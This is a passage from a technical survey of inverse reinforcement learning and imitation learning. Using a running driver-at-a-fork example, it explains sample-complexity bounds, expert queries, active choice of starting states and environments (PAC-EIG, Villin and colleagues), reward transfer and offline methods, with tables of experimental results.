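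The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, also approaches its best achievable value at the rate 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. Earlier results for similar measures gave 1/√n, so halving the gap to the best value takes twice as many recordings instead of four times as many. The error in the weights still shrinks at the rate 1/√n, because the theorem's 1/n bound applies to the square of that error.

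Unlike an earlier result by the same authors, the theorem also does not require the expert to visit all states evenly. This is possible because it weights the error in each feature by how much that feature affects the modelled behaviour. Suppose the driver meets an ambulance at the fork once in 10,000 trips, a separate weight governs the choice on those trips, and the driver again splits 90 to 10. After 100,000 trips, a standard large-sample calculation gives an error of about 0.01 in the ordinary weight and about 1 in the ambulance weight, yet both errors contribute equally to the weighted error. Coverage also affects when the theorem applies, since the number of trajectories that counts as "large enough" grows as the least visible feature becomes harder to detect.

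The linear features supply much of the information that the earlier theorems obtained by querying the expert. If a driver dislikes hard braking on the ramp, a shared weight on braking implies the same dislike on the grass verge, where the driver has never been observed. That prediction comes from the researcher's choice of features and cannot be tested against the recordings.

### Good luck in the record

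A more direct way to fit the same model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show exactly how the two methods are related. For any trajectory,

β · (−log-probability of the actions) = min-max loss + Σ ( V(next state) − expected V(next state) ).

The sum measures luck, including luck in the starting state. If nothing in the environment is random, as in text generation, the sum is zero and the two methods give the same answer.

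When transitions are random, luck averages out over infinitely many trajectories but not over a finite record. Suppose the side road leads to X, worth 1, half the time and to Y, worth 0, otherwise. If six of ten recorded trips down it reach X, the luck terms add up to 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. The min-max loss is based on the rewards the driver happened to collect, so it counts this luck as part of what the driver was aiming for, whereas maximum likelihood uses only the driver's choices.

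This suggests that maximum likelihood would need fewer recordings in a random environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect. But the problem becomes non-convex there, so a search can stop at a poor answer, while the min-max loss stays convex. They leave open whether any method of this kind can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even in small finite problems.

### What a known environment adds to imitation

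Knowing the environment often doesn't give IRL a large advantage over behavioural cloning, which ignores it, when the goal is to match the expert's trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning also reaches an error of order d/n if d features describe the expert's policy in a suitable form. IRL is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is not, as with a driver who cares about two things but responds differently in 800 situations. It also has an advantage when the goal is to score well under some reward in the class rather than to match every detail of the trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and co-authors that, for continuous actions, cloning's errors grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. A learner that uses the environment avoids this as long as the reward that matters belongs to its class.

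Rajaraman and colleagues measured the advantage of knowing the transitions in finite problems with S states and episodes of H steps. Their learner has N trajectories from a deterministic expert and tries to match the expert's total reward without observing the reward. When it does not know the transitions, its worst-case loss is of order SH²/N, even if it can query the expert. The chance of reaching a state missing from the demonstrations is about S/N at each step, or SH/N over an episode, and a wrong action there can lose up to H steps of reward.

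A learner that knows the transitions can do better, because it can plan its way back to states that the expert visits. MIMIC-MD, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, has a loss of at most order SH^1.5/N. With 100 states and 10 steps, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes about 32,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. With 100 steps, the reduction is tenfold. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that no algorithm can lower the power of H further when there are at least three states.

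Unlike most IRL work, these bounds do not assume that the expert is optimal. The 2021 paper shows that this assumption can substantially improve the guarantee. In problems with three states and a reward only at the last step, a learner that can assume an optimal expert can reduce its loss to order 1/N, regardless of the horizon. Without that assumption, no algorithm can guarantee even √H/N with high probability.

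These results all concern the value of a policy. MIMIC-MD produces a driving policy that earns about as much as the expert's under the true reward, whatever that reward is, but it does not recover the reward itself.

### A simulator built from recordings

Many projects have no simulator but do have recordings of how the environment responds. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) use such recordings to build a simulator. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, has two stages.

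In the first, the learner fits a model of the environment to recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the next state. These transitions can come from anybody and need no expert labels. The learner also computes a penalty for each state and action that grows with the model's uncertainty. In the experiments, several neural networks each predict a range of possible next states, and one version of the penalty is the widest range that any of them predicts.

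In the second stage, the learner looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely, assuming the expert plans in the fitted model and avoids penalised actions. It alternates between improving a policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward to favour an expert trajectory over one simulated from that policy.

The guarantee concerns how well the learned reward explains the expert. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits and Sᴱ the set of states. If the recordings contain enough transitions for every pair in Ω, and a total of at least order

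|Ω| · |Sᴱ| · log(|Ω|/δ)/((1 − γ)²ε²),

then the best reward that the learner can find has a log-likelihood within ε of the maximum. When the reward is linear in known features, the algorithm cannot get stuck at a worse one. The theorem counts transitions and treats the distribution of the expert's trajectories as known, so it does not say how many demonstrations the learner needs.

Zeng and colleagues stress that the recordings need to cover only what the expert does. This is consistent with the fork example, where the learner had to know about the road the driver avoided, because the theorem compares the likelihoods of the learned reward and the best reward, both computed by planning in the same fitted model with the same penalties. If the model is wrong about the side road, it is wrong for both rewards, and the comparison does not measure that error.

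The coverage condition is also stricter than it looks. The method assumes a policy that gives every action a positive probability. An expert who followed such a policy would eventually try every action in every reachable state, and Ω would include them all. The condition is less demanding only for experts who never try some actions, and those experts do not fit the assumed model exactly.

### Why a fitted model cannot show an untaken road

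If no recorded trip takes the side road, a neural network trained on the recordings will still return a prediction for it, based on the network's design and the side road's similarities to recorded roads. The prediction may well be right, since roads that look alike often lead to similar places. But the fitted model is computed entirely from the recordings, so two environments that produce the same recordings also produce the same model. The impossibility proofs for fixed recordings therefore still apply. A simulator built on the laws of motion or a road map is different because it contains facts that the recordings lack.

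The penalty guards against trusting such predictions, but it can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose 18 of 20 recorded trips take the main road, and the model's predictions of where the side road leads are very uncertain. With β = 1, the driver's choices imply that the main road is better by 2.2 in total. If the penalty on the side road is also 2.2, it accounts for the whole difference, and a reward under which both roads are equally good fits the trips perfectly. Someone who later used that reward with an accurate map, and therefore without the penalty, would predict that the driver takes each road half the time.

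RLP, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, can underestimate the reward for the side road but, with high probability, does not overestimate it. Offline ML-IRL puts the penalty in the planning problem and fits the reward with that penalty in place, so it can overestimate the reward for a poorly recorded action.

More transitions down the side road, from any driver, would shrink the penalty and with it the distortion. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark tests, the method came closest to the expert's performance when it used the dataset that best covered the expert's states and actions.

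## What theorems say about asking people more questions

A simulator can show the learner where an action leads, but not what the expert would do in a state the demonstrations don't cover. If the expert is still available, the learner can ask for the expert's action in states the learner reaches itself, have the expert start from a state the learner chooses, or have the expert perform the task in an altered environment. Theorists have studied all three, and the benefits vary widely.

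### A lesson in which questions gain nothing

Rajaraman and colleagues let a learner act for N episodes and see, in every state it reaches, the exact probability that the expert would choose each action. In the worst case, the learner's expected total reward still falls short of the expert's by at least order SH²/N. Behavioural cloning from N recordings of a deterministic expert already achieves a shortfall of that order, so querying the expert does not improve the worst-case rate.

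The environment in their proof lasts H steps. At each step, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a state the learner cannot leave, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Most draws give the same state, but S − 2 others each come up with probability 1/(N + 1).

A given rare junction has a (1 − 1/(N + 1))ᴺ chance of never coming up at a given step in N lessons, which is at least 1/e (about 37%). On a later drive, the learner therefore meets junctions it has no answer for about as often as a copying learner does, and its wrong guesses there are just as harmful.

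The learner may also ask the instructor questions on the motorway, but the answers there are useless. It learns most by always doing what the instructor would do, which produces the same data as a recording of the instructor.

The difficulty of reaching the rare junctions limits the learner. In the running example with 100 states and 10 steps, a learner with an expert oracle could learn a deterministic expert's whole policy by asking 1,000 questions, but a learner that must first reach each state needs about 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants, to reduce the worst-case loss to 0.1.

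### When a mistake is cheap to undo

Few real roads punish one wrong turn so severely. Theorists measure the cost of a mistake by the recoverability parameter,

μ = max [ Qₕ(s, expert's action) − Qₕ(s, a) ], over all states s, actions a and steps h.

Q is the value under the expert policy, so μ is the most value that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the driving lesson μ is close to H, but it might be 1 on a road where the next exit leads back to the route. For continuous actions such as steering, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition, which is that changing the action by some amount changes its value by at most μ times that amount.

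Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, study how much a learner gains by asking questions when μ is limited. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the result as a loss that grows as μH for a learner that asks questions and as H² for one that has only recordings. With 100 states, 10 steps and μ = 1, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes about 10,000 episodes with questions and 100,000 without, ignoring constants and logarithms. If μ is as large as H, the advantage disappears.

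*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows where the advantage comes from. In its examples, there is a penalty of 1 for every step spent outside one particular state. The expert stays in that state and would return directly if it ever left. Because it never leaves, its recordings don't show how to return, and a learner that copies them may stay outside for the rest of the episode after one mistake. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, its total penalty can reach order T²ε. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state visited and retrains the learner on the answers. The learner then knows how to return, so if returning takes k steps, its total penalty is of order kTε. With 100 steps, a 1% chance of a mistake and a three-step return, these formulas give a penalty of about 3 for DAgger and 100 for copying.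 DAgger does no better than copying if returning is impossible.

### An expert who follows the same rule at every step

Foster and colleagues show that the gap also depends on how much the expert's policy changes from step to step. They analyse behavioural cloning that picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. For a deterministic expert, its loss is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

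where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers and n is the number of recorded trajectories. With 100 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies that stay the same at every step. If the policy may change freely over ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰. For rewards of at most 1 per step and δ = 0.05, a loss of 0.1 takes about 130,000 recordings in the first case and 1.3 million in the second.

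The extra factor of H therefore comes from learning a separate policy for each step. If the expert uses the same policy at every step, each recording demonstrates it H times, and the loss from copying grows only in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that asking questions cannot improve on this in general. In their example, which has two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, every learner has a loss of at least order H/n, even if it knows the transitions and asks questions. They note that almost all practical work on imitation shares parameters across steps, so the case where questions clearly help in theory is uncommon in practice.

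If the expert acts at random, the loss may fall only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound at this rate that also applies to learners that ask questions.

These theorems assume that the learner's set of policies contains the expert's, and compare worst cases. Foster and colleagues expect questions to help in particular problems and construct three examples, which they admit are somewhat contrived.

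- An expert may make a complicated, random first move and a simple second one. A copying learner has to master the complicated rule. A learner that can ask may make any first move, find out how to correct it and match the expert's reward after a handful of episodes.
- An expert may report how good each action is, instead of naming one. This can save an arbitrarily large number of episodes, but only if the learner chooses which states to visit. The same reports attached to recorded trajectories do not help.
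- The environment may contain a state in which the expert's action gives away the whole policy, but which the expert never enters. Recordings cannot include it. DAgger does not look for it either, whereas a learner that goes there on purpose needs very few episodes.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) develops the idea that values can be simpler than behaviour. Its learners query the expert and use a set of candidate value functions that must include the expert's own. The amount of data they need depends on the size of that set, not on the complexity of the expert's policy.

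All these results measure how well the learner performs, and a learner can perform well without knowing the reward. Answers given during learning are more clearly useful for recovering rewards, since AceIRL and RLE rely on them for their guarantees in the states a learner can reach.

### Choosing where the expert starts

A learner that can place the expert in any state should avoid asking about states where it can already predict the expert's action probabilities. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced IRL in which the learner chooses its questions. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and asks in the state where it is most uncertain about those action probabilities. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) later introduced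 a method based on binary search.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncertainty about the expert's probabilities is an imperfect guide to where to ask. Its example amounts to two junctions. At the first, the learner knows that the left road is better, by either 4 or 6 with equal probability. At the second, each road is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner does not know which is better. The 2009 rule scores the first junction at 1 bit and the second at 0.86 bits, so the learner asks at the first, where the answer can only help determine whether the expert takes the left road 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time.

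Later rules have other weaknesses. One selects starting states from which the learner's policy might lose a lot, but the mistake may happen much later in the trajectory. Another favors trajectories on which the expert's actions are hard to predict. It can repeatedly select a jail cell, where the expert acts at random because every action has the same result.

### How PAC-EIG picks its next question

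Bajgar and colleagues propose a rule called PAC-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain. Their expert makes mistakes, choosing action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp( η · Q*(s, a) ),

where Q* is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally. The number η measures the expert's precision and plays the role of 1/β in the entropy model of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The learner knows η and all the transition probabilities. Only the reward is unknown, and the learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, which it updates after every answer.

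The learner then repeats these steps.

1. Draw many possible sets of action values from the current distribution.
2. Form a provisional policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be the best.
3. For each draw, compare the provisional action with every alternative. Label it "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise, where γ is the discount factor.
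4. For each possible starting state, simulate the expert's answers under the different draws, and calculate how much an answer would reveal about the labels on average.
5. Ask the expert to start from the state with the highest score, and update the distribution.

The threshold is (1 − γ)ε because losses below that amount at every step add up to less than ε after discounting. The first of the two junctions scores 0 because its label is "correct" whether the left road is better by 4 or by 6. With η = 2, an answer at the second junction would reveal about 0.05 bits about the labels, so PAC-EIG selects that junction for its query.

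The aim is a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is the learner's belief after receiving the answers, so the guarantee depends on the prior. A prior that gave no weight to the driver's real motives could leave the learner confident in a bad policy, but the guarantees for feasible sets hold for every problem in a class and need no prior.

### How many answers the theorem allows for

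The convergence proof compares how much the learner has to find out with how much it learns from each answer. As long as no policy meets the target, there is some state where the provisional action is worse than the best by at least (1 − γ)ε with probability at least δ/S. The expert would behave differently there depending on whether the provisional action is right, so one answer has to provide a certain minimum of information. The labels contain only a finite amount of uncertainty at the start, so dividing that amount by the minimum limits the expected number of answers to

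4 log 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / ( δ · (1 − exp(−η(1 − γ)ε))² ).

With 100 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and η = 1, this comes to about 280 trillion answers. For a perfectly precise expert, the formula still gives 28 billion, although 100 answers from such an expert would reveal a best action in every state. The theorem shows that the method finishes, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a person would have to spend answering. In one simulated test, a variant of PAC-EIG met a similar target within 50 answers.

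The bound also applies when the expert supplies whole trajectories, because a trajectory is at least as informative as an answer in any single state along it. Driving in a simulator for a while may suit a person better than labelling thousands of unrelated snapshots.

PAC-EIG assumes that researchers know the transitions and the precision η, and both could be hard to determine. Researchers with only recordings don't know all the transitions. As in the entropy model, they can infer only the product of η and the strength of a preference from choices, so η is hard to determine separately. If they set η too low, they will overestimate how much the driver cares, and the theorem doesn't cover that error.

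The guarantee also concerns a policy for the environment where the expert answers. Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule, Reward-EIG, which scores how much an answer would reveal about the reward itself, but they prove no bound for it. Even unlimited answers would not fully determine the reward, because they all come from one environment.

### Why more answers in one environment are not enough

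At the fork, the main road leads to X and the side road to Y. Suppose that η = 1 and the driver takes the main road on 90% of trips. The driver's choices then show that

(main + X) − (side + Y) = 2.2.

With a million more trips, we could estimate the 2.2 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it comes from liking the main road and how much from wanting to reach X. Raising the reward for the main road by 1 and lowering the reward for X by 1 leaves every choice at the fork unchanged.

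Now suppose that someone swaps the destinations, so that the main road leads to Y and the side road to X, and the driver takes the main road on only 27% of trips. This gives a second equation,

(main + Y) − (side + X) = −1.0.

Adding the two equations gives main − side = 0.6, and subtracting them gives X − Y = 1.6. The driver slightly prefers the main road and strongly prefers X. If both roads led to the same place, the driver would take the main road on about 65% of trips. We could not have predicted this from the first environment alone.

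The general reason follows from the formula for feasible rewards. Adding V(s) − E[V(s′)] to a reward doesn't change behaviour, for any function V of the state, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next. The expectation depends on where actions lead, so an addition that has no effect in one environment usually changes behaviour in another.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. An agent that chooses the tasks itself can identify the reward if each demonstration reveals the person's whole policy for the task. If an adversary chooses the tasks, the agent can still limit the number of surprises.

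### Choosing the environment

Demonstrations reveal a whole policy only as their number goes to infinity, so a practical method has to work with a finite sample. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that information gain can rank environments as well as starting states. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues introduced the first method with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It suits projects where changing the environment is easier than getting more of a skilled person's time, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

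The learner has a fixed set of environments with the same states, actions and reward but different transitions. The reward is linear in known features, and the expert follows the entropy model with a known η. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment and receives m expert trajectories from it.

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner goes through the environments in turn. It fits the feature weights with the min-max loss that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analysed for a single environment, ignoring any combination of weights that an environment cannot reveal.
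2. In the active phase, it calculates an information gain for every environment, asks for demonstrations in the one with the largest, refits the weights and repeats.

The information gain is large if behaviour in an environment depends strongly on combinations of weights about which the learner still knows little. The rule works because of a bound on what the learner could lose by planning with its estimated reward:

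loss in an environment ≤ constant × its information gain × remaining uncertainty about the weights.

The uncertainty term is the same for every environment, so the environment with the largest gain is also where the learned reward might fail most badly. Asking questions in that environment reduces its gain and the gain of any others that depend on the same weights.

If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds, the loss in the worst environment of the set is at most of order

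d* · d_U/(nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal between them, and d* is an effective dimension, equal to d_U/η when transitions are deterministic. With d_U = 10 and η = 1, a loss of 0.1 takes about 1,000 trajectories, ignoring constants. The rate does not depend on how many environments are in the set. If the learner simply took turns throughout, the guarantee would contain the number of environments in place of d_U, because it might keep returning to environments with nothing left to reveal. With 100 environments, that is ten times as many trajectories.

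The number of environments affects the warm-up, which may have to cycle through all of them many times. The amount of information the warm-up must collect grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so episodes twice as long require 16 times as much. The warm-up's length also depends on the unknown reward, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Villin and colleagues consider the requirement conservative and choose the length by hand.

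The bound improves as the expert gives more trajectories per round, up to ηd*H² trajectories (1,000 in the example with ten steps), so the learner needs fewer changes of environment. The learner can also choose all the environments beforehand, so the expert doesn't have to wait while it calculates the next request. If the assumed η is wrong, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed model.

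### What the available environments never reveal

For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that no demonstration within the set can reduce. This term depends on how large the weights may be and on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to combinations of weights that cannot be learned from any of the available environments.

Suppose that in every available version of the fork, the main road leads to X and the side road to Y, and only the traffic differs. The learner can estimate the total difference of 2.2 to any precision, but it cannot determine how much comes from the roads and how much from the destinations. Its prediction could therefore be badly wrong on a fork with the destinations swapped. Adding one swapped fork to the set would remove the error, but another thousand demonstrations on the existing forks would not. Which environments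 are available can therefore matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

### Carrying a reward over without new questions

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that cannot ask any more questions. The learner has demonstrations from one source environment, such as a test track, and wants a good policy for one known target environment, such as city streets. It also has recorded transitions from both environments. Anyone may have produced the target transitions, but the source transitions must come from an expert who follows the entropy model.

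Since one environment leaves the reward ambiguous, Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assumption. The researcher chooses an anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. At the fork, an anchor might set the rewards for the side road, X and Y to 0. The driver's choices then imply a reward of 2.2 for the main road.

When the destinations are swapped, the prediction depends on the anchor. The reward from this anchor predicts that the driver will take the main road on 90% of trips, but the true figure is 27%. An anchor under which X has a reward of 1.6 would have predicted correctly, but the demonstrations fit both anchors equally well. The theorems of Hao and colleagues guarantee that the learner approaches the best policy for the anchored reward. Whether that reward is the expert's depends on what the researcher already knows. The method of Villin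 and colleagues gets that knowledge from demonstrations in a second environment.

Given an anchor, Hao and colleagues compare two ways of using the data. The modular method estimates the reward from the source and then plans in the target as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries directly into the plan. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. Small errors in the source equation then cancel to first order, but sampling error from both datasets remains.

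Both methods require coverage, meaning the target recordings must include the states and actions that the best target policy would visit. The coupled method requires the source recordings to include them too. Villin and colleagues don't require coverage, but they do require an expert willing to demonstrate in several environments.

### Which gap each question fills

A fixed set of demonstrations can lack the expert's actions in some states, contain too few samples, or fit several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The table matches these gaps to the methods and lists what each method requires the learner to know about the environment.

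| What the learner obtains | Missing expert actions | Too few samples | Ambiguity between rewards | Knowledge of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's action in states it reaches | Filled in reachable states | Helps if mistakes are cheap and the policy changes from step to step | Remains | Comes from the learner's own actions |
| Expert's behaviour from starting states it picks | Filled wherever it asks | Helps by avoiding uninformative questions | Remains | Assumed |
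| Demonstrations in environments it picks | Predicted from the fitted reward | Helps by avoiding uninformative environments | Reduced as far as the set of environments allows | Assumed for every environment |
| No new answers, but an anchor | Predicted from the anchored reward | Remains | Removed by assumption | Comes from recordings of both environments |

The last column matters because answers about what to do don't show where other actions would have led. If the driver always takes the main road and nobody has seen where the side road leads, the driver will give the same answers at the fork, at X and at Y whether the side road leads to X or to Y. When a reward's fit depends on where the side road leads, the learner cannot tell whether the reward fits, however often it asks.

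A demonstration shows a little more than an answer, because it also records where the driver's actions lead. Requesting more trips will eventually show the learner where a side road goes if the driver takes it on one trip in ten, but not if the driver never takes it. In that case, someone else has to drive down it, or the learner has to try it in a simulator.

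## Experiments in which a program plays the expert

The worst-case bound for PAC-EIG ran to trillions of answers in a problem with 100 states, so it is little help in estimating how many questions a typical problem takes. Researchers can measure that with a simulated expert. They choose a true reward, compute the expert's policy for that reward, and sample answers or trajectories from the policy. They can then compare two learners that have the same expert and environment and differ only in what they may ask or how they choose their questions.

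### How many samples a simulator saves

AceIRL, the exploring learner, can query a state only after reaching it through its own actions. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares it with a learner that can query both oracles anywhere and samples every state and action equally often. Each sample consists of a next state and an action from a deterministic expert. The table shows the average number of samples, over 50 random seeds, that each learner needed before its policy's loss fell below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst.

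| Environment | Both oracles, uniform sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple version | AceIRL, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random problems | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In Four Paths, the agent starts at a junction of four paths, each ten states long, and up to 30% of its moves go the wrong way. Double Chain is a row of 31 states with the agent in the middle and the reward at one end. In both, the learner without a simulator needed between five and six times as many samples as the learner with one, even with the best exploration method. The worst-case bounds are the same for both forms of access, so they do not reflect this difference. In the small grid and the random problems, the simulator saved almost no samples,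 because a few steps in any direction soon cover the whole environment.

The simple version of AceIRL did worse than random exploration in Four Paths, but the full version was the best explorer in both large environments. Its lead depended on frequent replanning. When it replanned every 200 episodes instead of every 50, it needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths and 20,400 in Double Chain, which was not much better than random exploration.

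These figures measure how well the learner acts in the environment it explored. Zhao and colleagues' objection to AceIRL's guarantee applies here too, because a learner can pass this test with a reward that would fail in another environment.

### Picking where the expert starts

Bajgar and colleagues tested their rules for choosing questions on three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. The learner knew where every move led and how precise the expert was, so only the reward was unknown.

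The first grid has a goal with a reward of 100 and three kinds of obstacle, each with an unknown penalty of up to 100. One corner is a jail where every action has the same result. The rule that favours hard-to-predict actions, published in 2023, selected the jail every time, so the demonstrations provided no useful information. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances.

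Bajgar and colleagues built the jail as a counterexample, so the result shows that the earlier rule can fail completely but doesn't show how often it does. But the rule also stalled after about 50 questions on an ordinary 8-by-8 grid with random rewards. It kept returning to squares where several actions were about equally good.

On that 8-by-8 grid, episodes could start anywhere and the expert was fairly erratic. With η = 2, it chose an action worth 1 less than the best about 14% as often as the best one. The new rules beat most of the older ones here. ActiveVaR, a 2018 rule that queries the expert where the current policy might lose most, roughly matched them, although it lacks their guarantee on the number of questions.

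The third grid was 10 by 10, with a more precise expert (η = 4) and only two possible starting squares, which meant that much of the grid hardly mattered. A variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to squares the learner's policy often visits reached zero loss by the 50th answer. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, which suggests the weighting made the difference. However, the convergence theorem is stated for the plain version.

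In an earlier workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared whole trajectories with single answers. The learner gained more information from one trajectory than from one answer. But trajectories contained 8.8 actions on average, and the learner gained more from that many single answers, each from a square it picked, than from one trajectory. In the jail grid, a single answer gave it nearly as much information as a trajectory, because almost all the information was in a few squares.

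### Picking the environment

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. They ran their first experiment with 20 random seeds on sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. They controlled how much the environments in a set differed in what demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward.

When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them had no advantage, and every method performed about equally well, including those that only imitate. When the environments gave different information, methods that used only one stopped improving, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

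After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount. In the "unevenly diverse" sets, some environments resembled the others and some were isolated.

| Method | Source of demonstrations | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
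|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Environments it picks | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | Each in turn, then its own picks | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Environments it picks | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
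| IRL in a fixed environment | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Environment design, an earlier method by Buening and co-authors, searches for environments where the current reward estimate should do worst. RIME trains one policy to handle many environments, and GAIL trains a reward and a policy against each other.

With evenly diverse sets of environments, nearly all the benefit came from seeing several of them, and taking turns worked almost as well as choosing actively. The active rule came close to taking turns on these sets. With unevenly diverse sets, choosing actively cut the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. The rule concentrated on the five environments most like the rest and on the most isolated one.

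IRL in a fixed environment did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns. Copying the expert's actions was apparently less harmful than planning with a reward that could be only partly determined from one environment.

The warm-up that the theorem requires made results worse in practice. On the unevenly diverse sets, using a third of the demonstrations for it raised the worst loss within the set by roughly 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled that loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the best-performing version. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may do well from the start because it picks environments that reveal something new.

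### Why an unsolvable maze can be worth a demonstration

The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, again with 20 seeds. The expert earned a reward for reaching any of three goal squares and waiting there, with a different amount for each goal. The mazes ranged from nearly empty to heavily walled, and walls cut off every goal in about a third of them.

After 20 trajectories, active choice without a warm-up reached the loss that taking turns reached after 100, which is enough to visit every maze once. Active choice with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. Active choice also did better with sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

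The algorithm often picked mazes with no reachable goal. When such a maze has an open layout, an expert who follows the entropy model wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Learning this would take many demonstrations in mazes where the expert heads straight for a goal.

In the 20-state problems, choosing all the environments before the first demonstration worked almost as well as choosing them along the way. The better versions of each had losses of 12.64 and 12.40, respectively, on unseen environments. In the mazes, choosing in advance did worse than taking turns. A learner that chooses in advance has to calculate as if every reward were zero, so it cannot take account of where the valuable goals are.

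### Recordings of different quality

In the experiments so far, the learner could query an expert, but Offline ML-IRL has only recorded transitions and a few expert trajectories. Zeng and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, using a policy trained on the true reward as the expert.

The transitions came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. "Medium" data come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-replay" data contain everything a policy experienced in training until it reached a set level of performance. "Medium-expert" data add a million transitions from an expert-level policy to the medium data. The table shows the learned policy's score as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over six seeds. Each expert trajectory has 1,000 steps.

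| Robot | Expert trajectories | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 50 | 68 | 95 | 24 |
| Hopper | 10 | 70 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 64 | 77 | 89 | 23 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 63 | 77 | 93 | 41 |
| Walker | 1 | 78 | 78 | 77 | 24 |
| Walker | 10 | 78 | 76 | 81 | 53 |

For the half-cheetah, using ten demonstration trajectories instead of one hardly changed the score, but moving from medium to medium-expert transition data raised it from 64% to 89%. Neither change had much effect on the walker's score.

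With one expert trajectory, Offline ML-IRL beat cloning by a wide margin on every robot. Part of that margin comes from Offline ML-IRL's additional data, because cloning used only the expert's trajectories. On the hopper with ten trajectories, cloning reached 92%, and Offline ML-IRL did worse unless its transitions included expert-level behaviour. A plausible reason is that the penalty on uncertain predictions discouraged the learner from entering states that the expert visited but the weaker policies rarely did.

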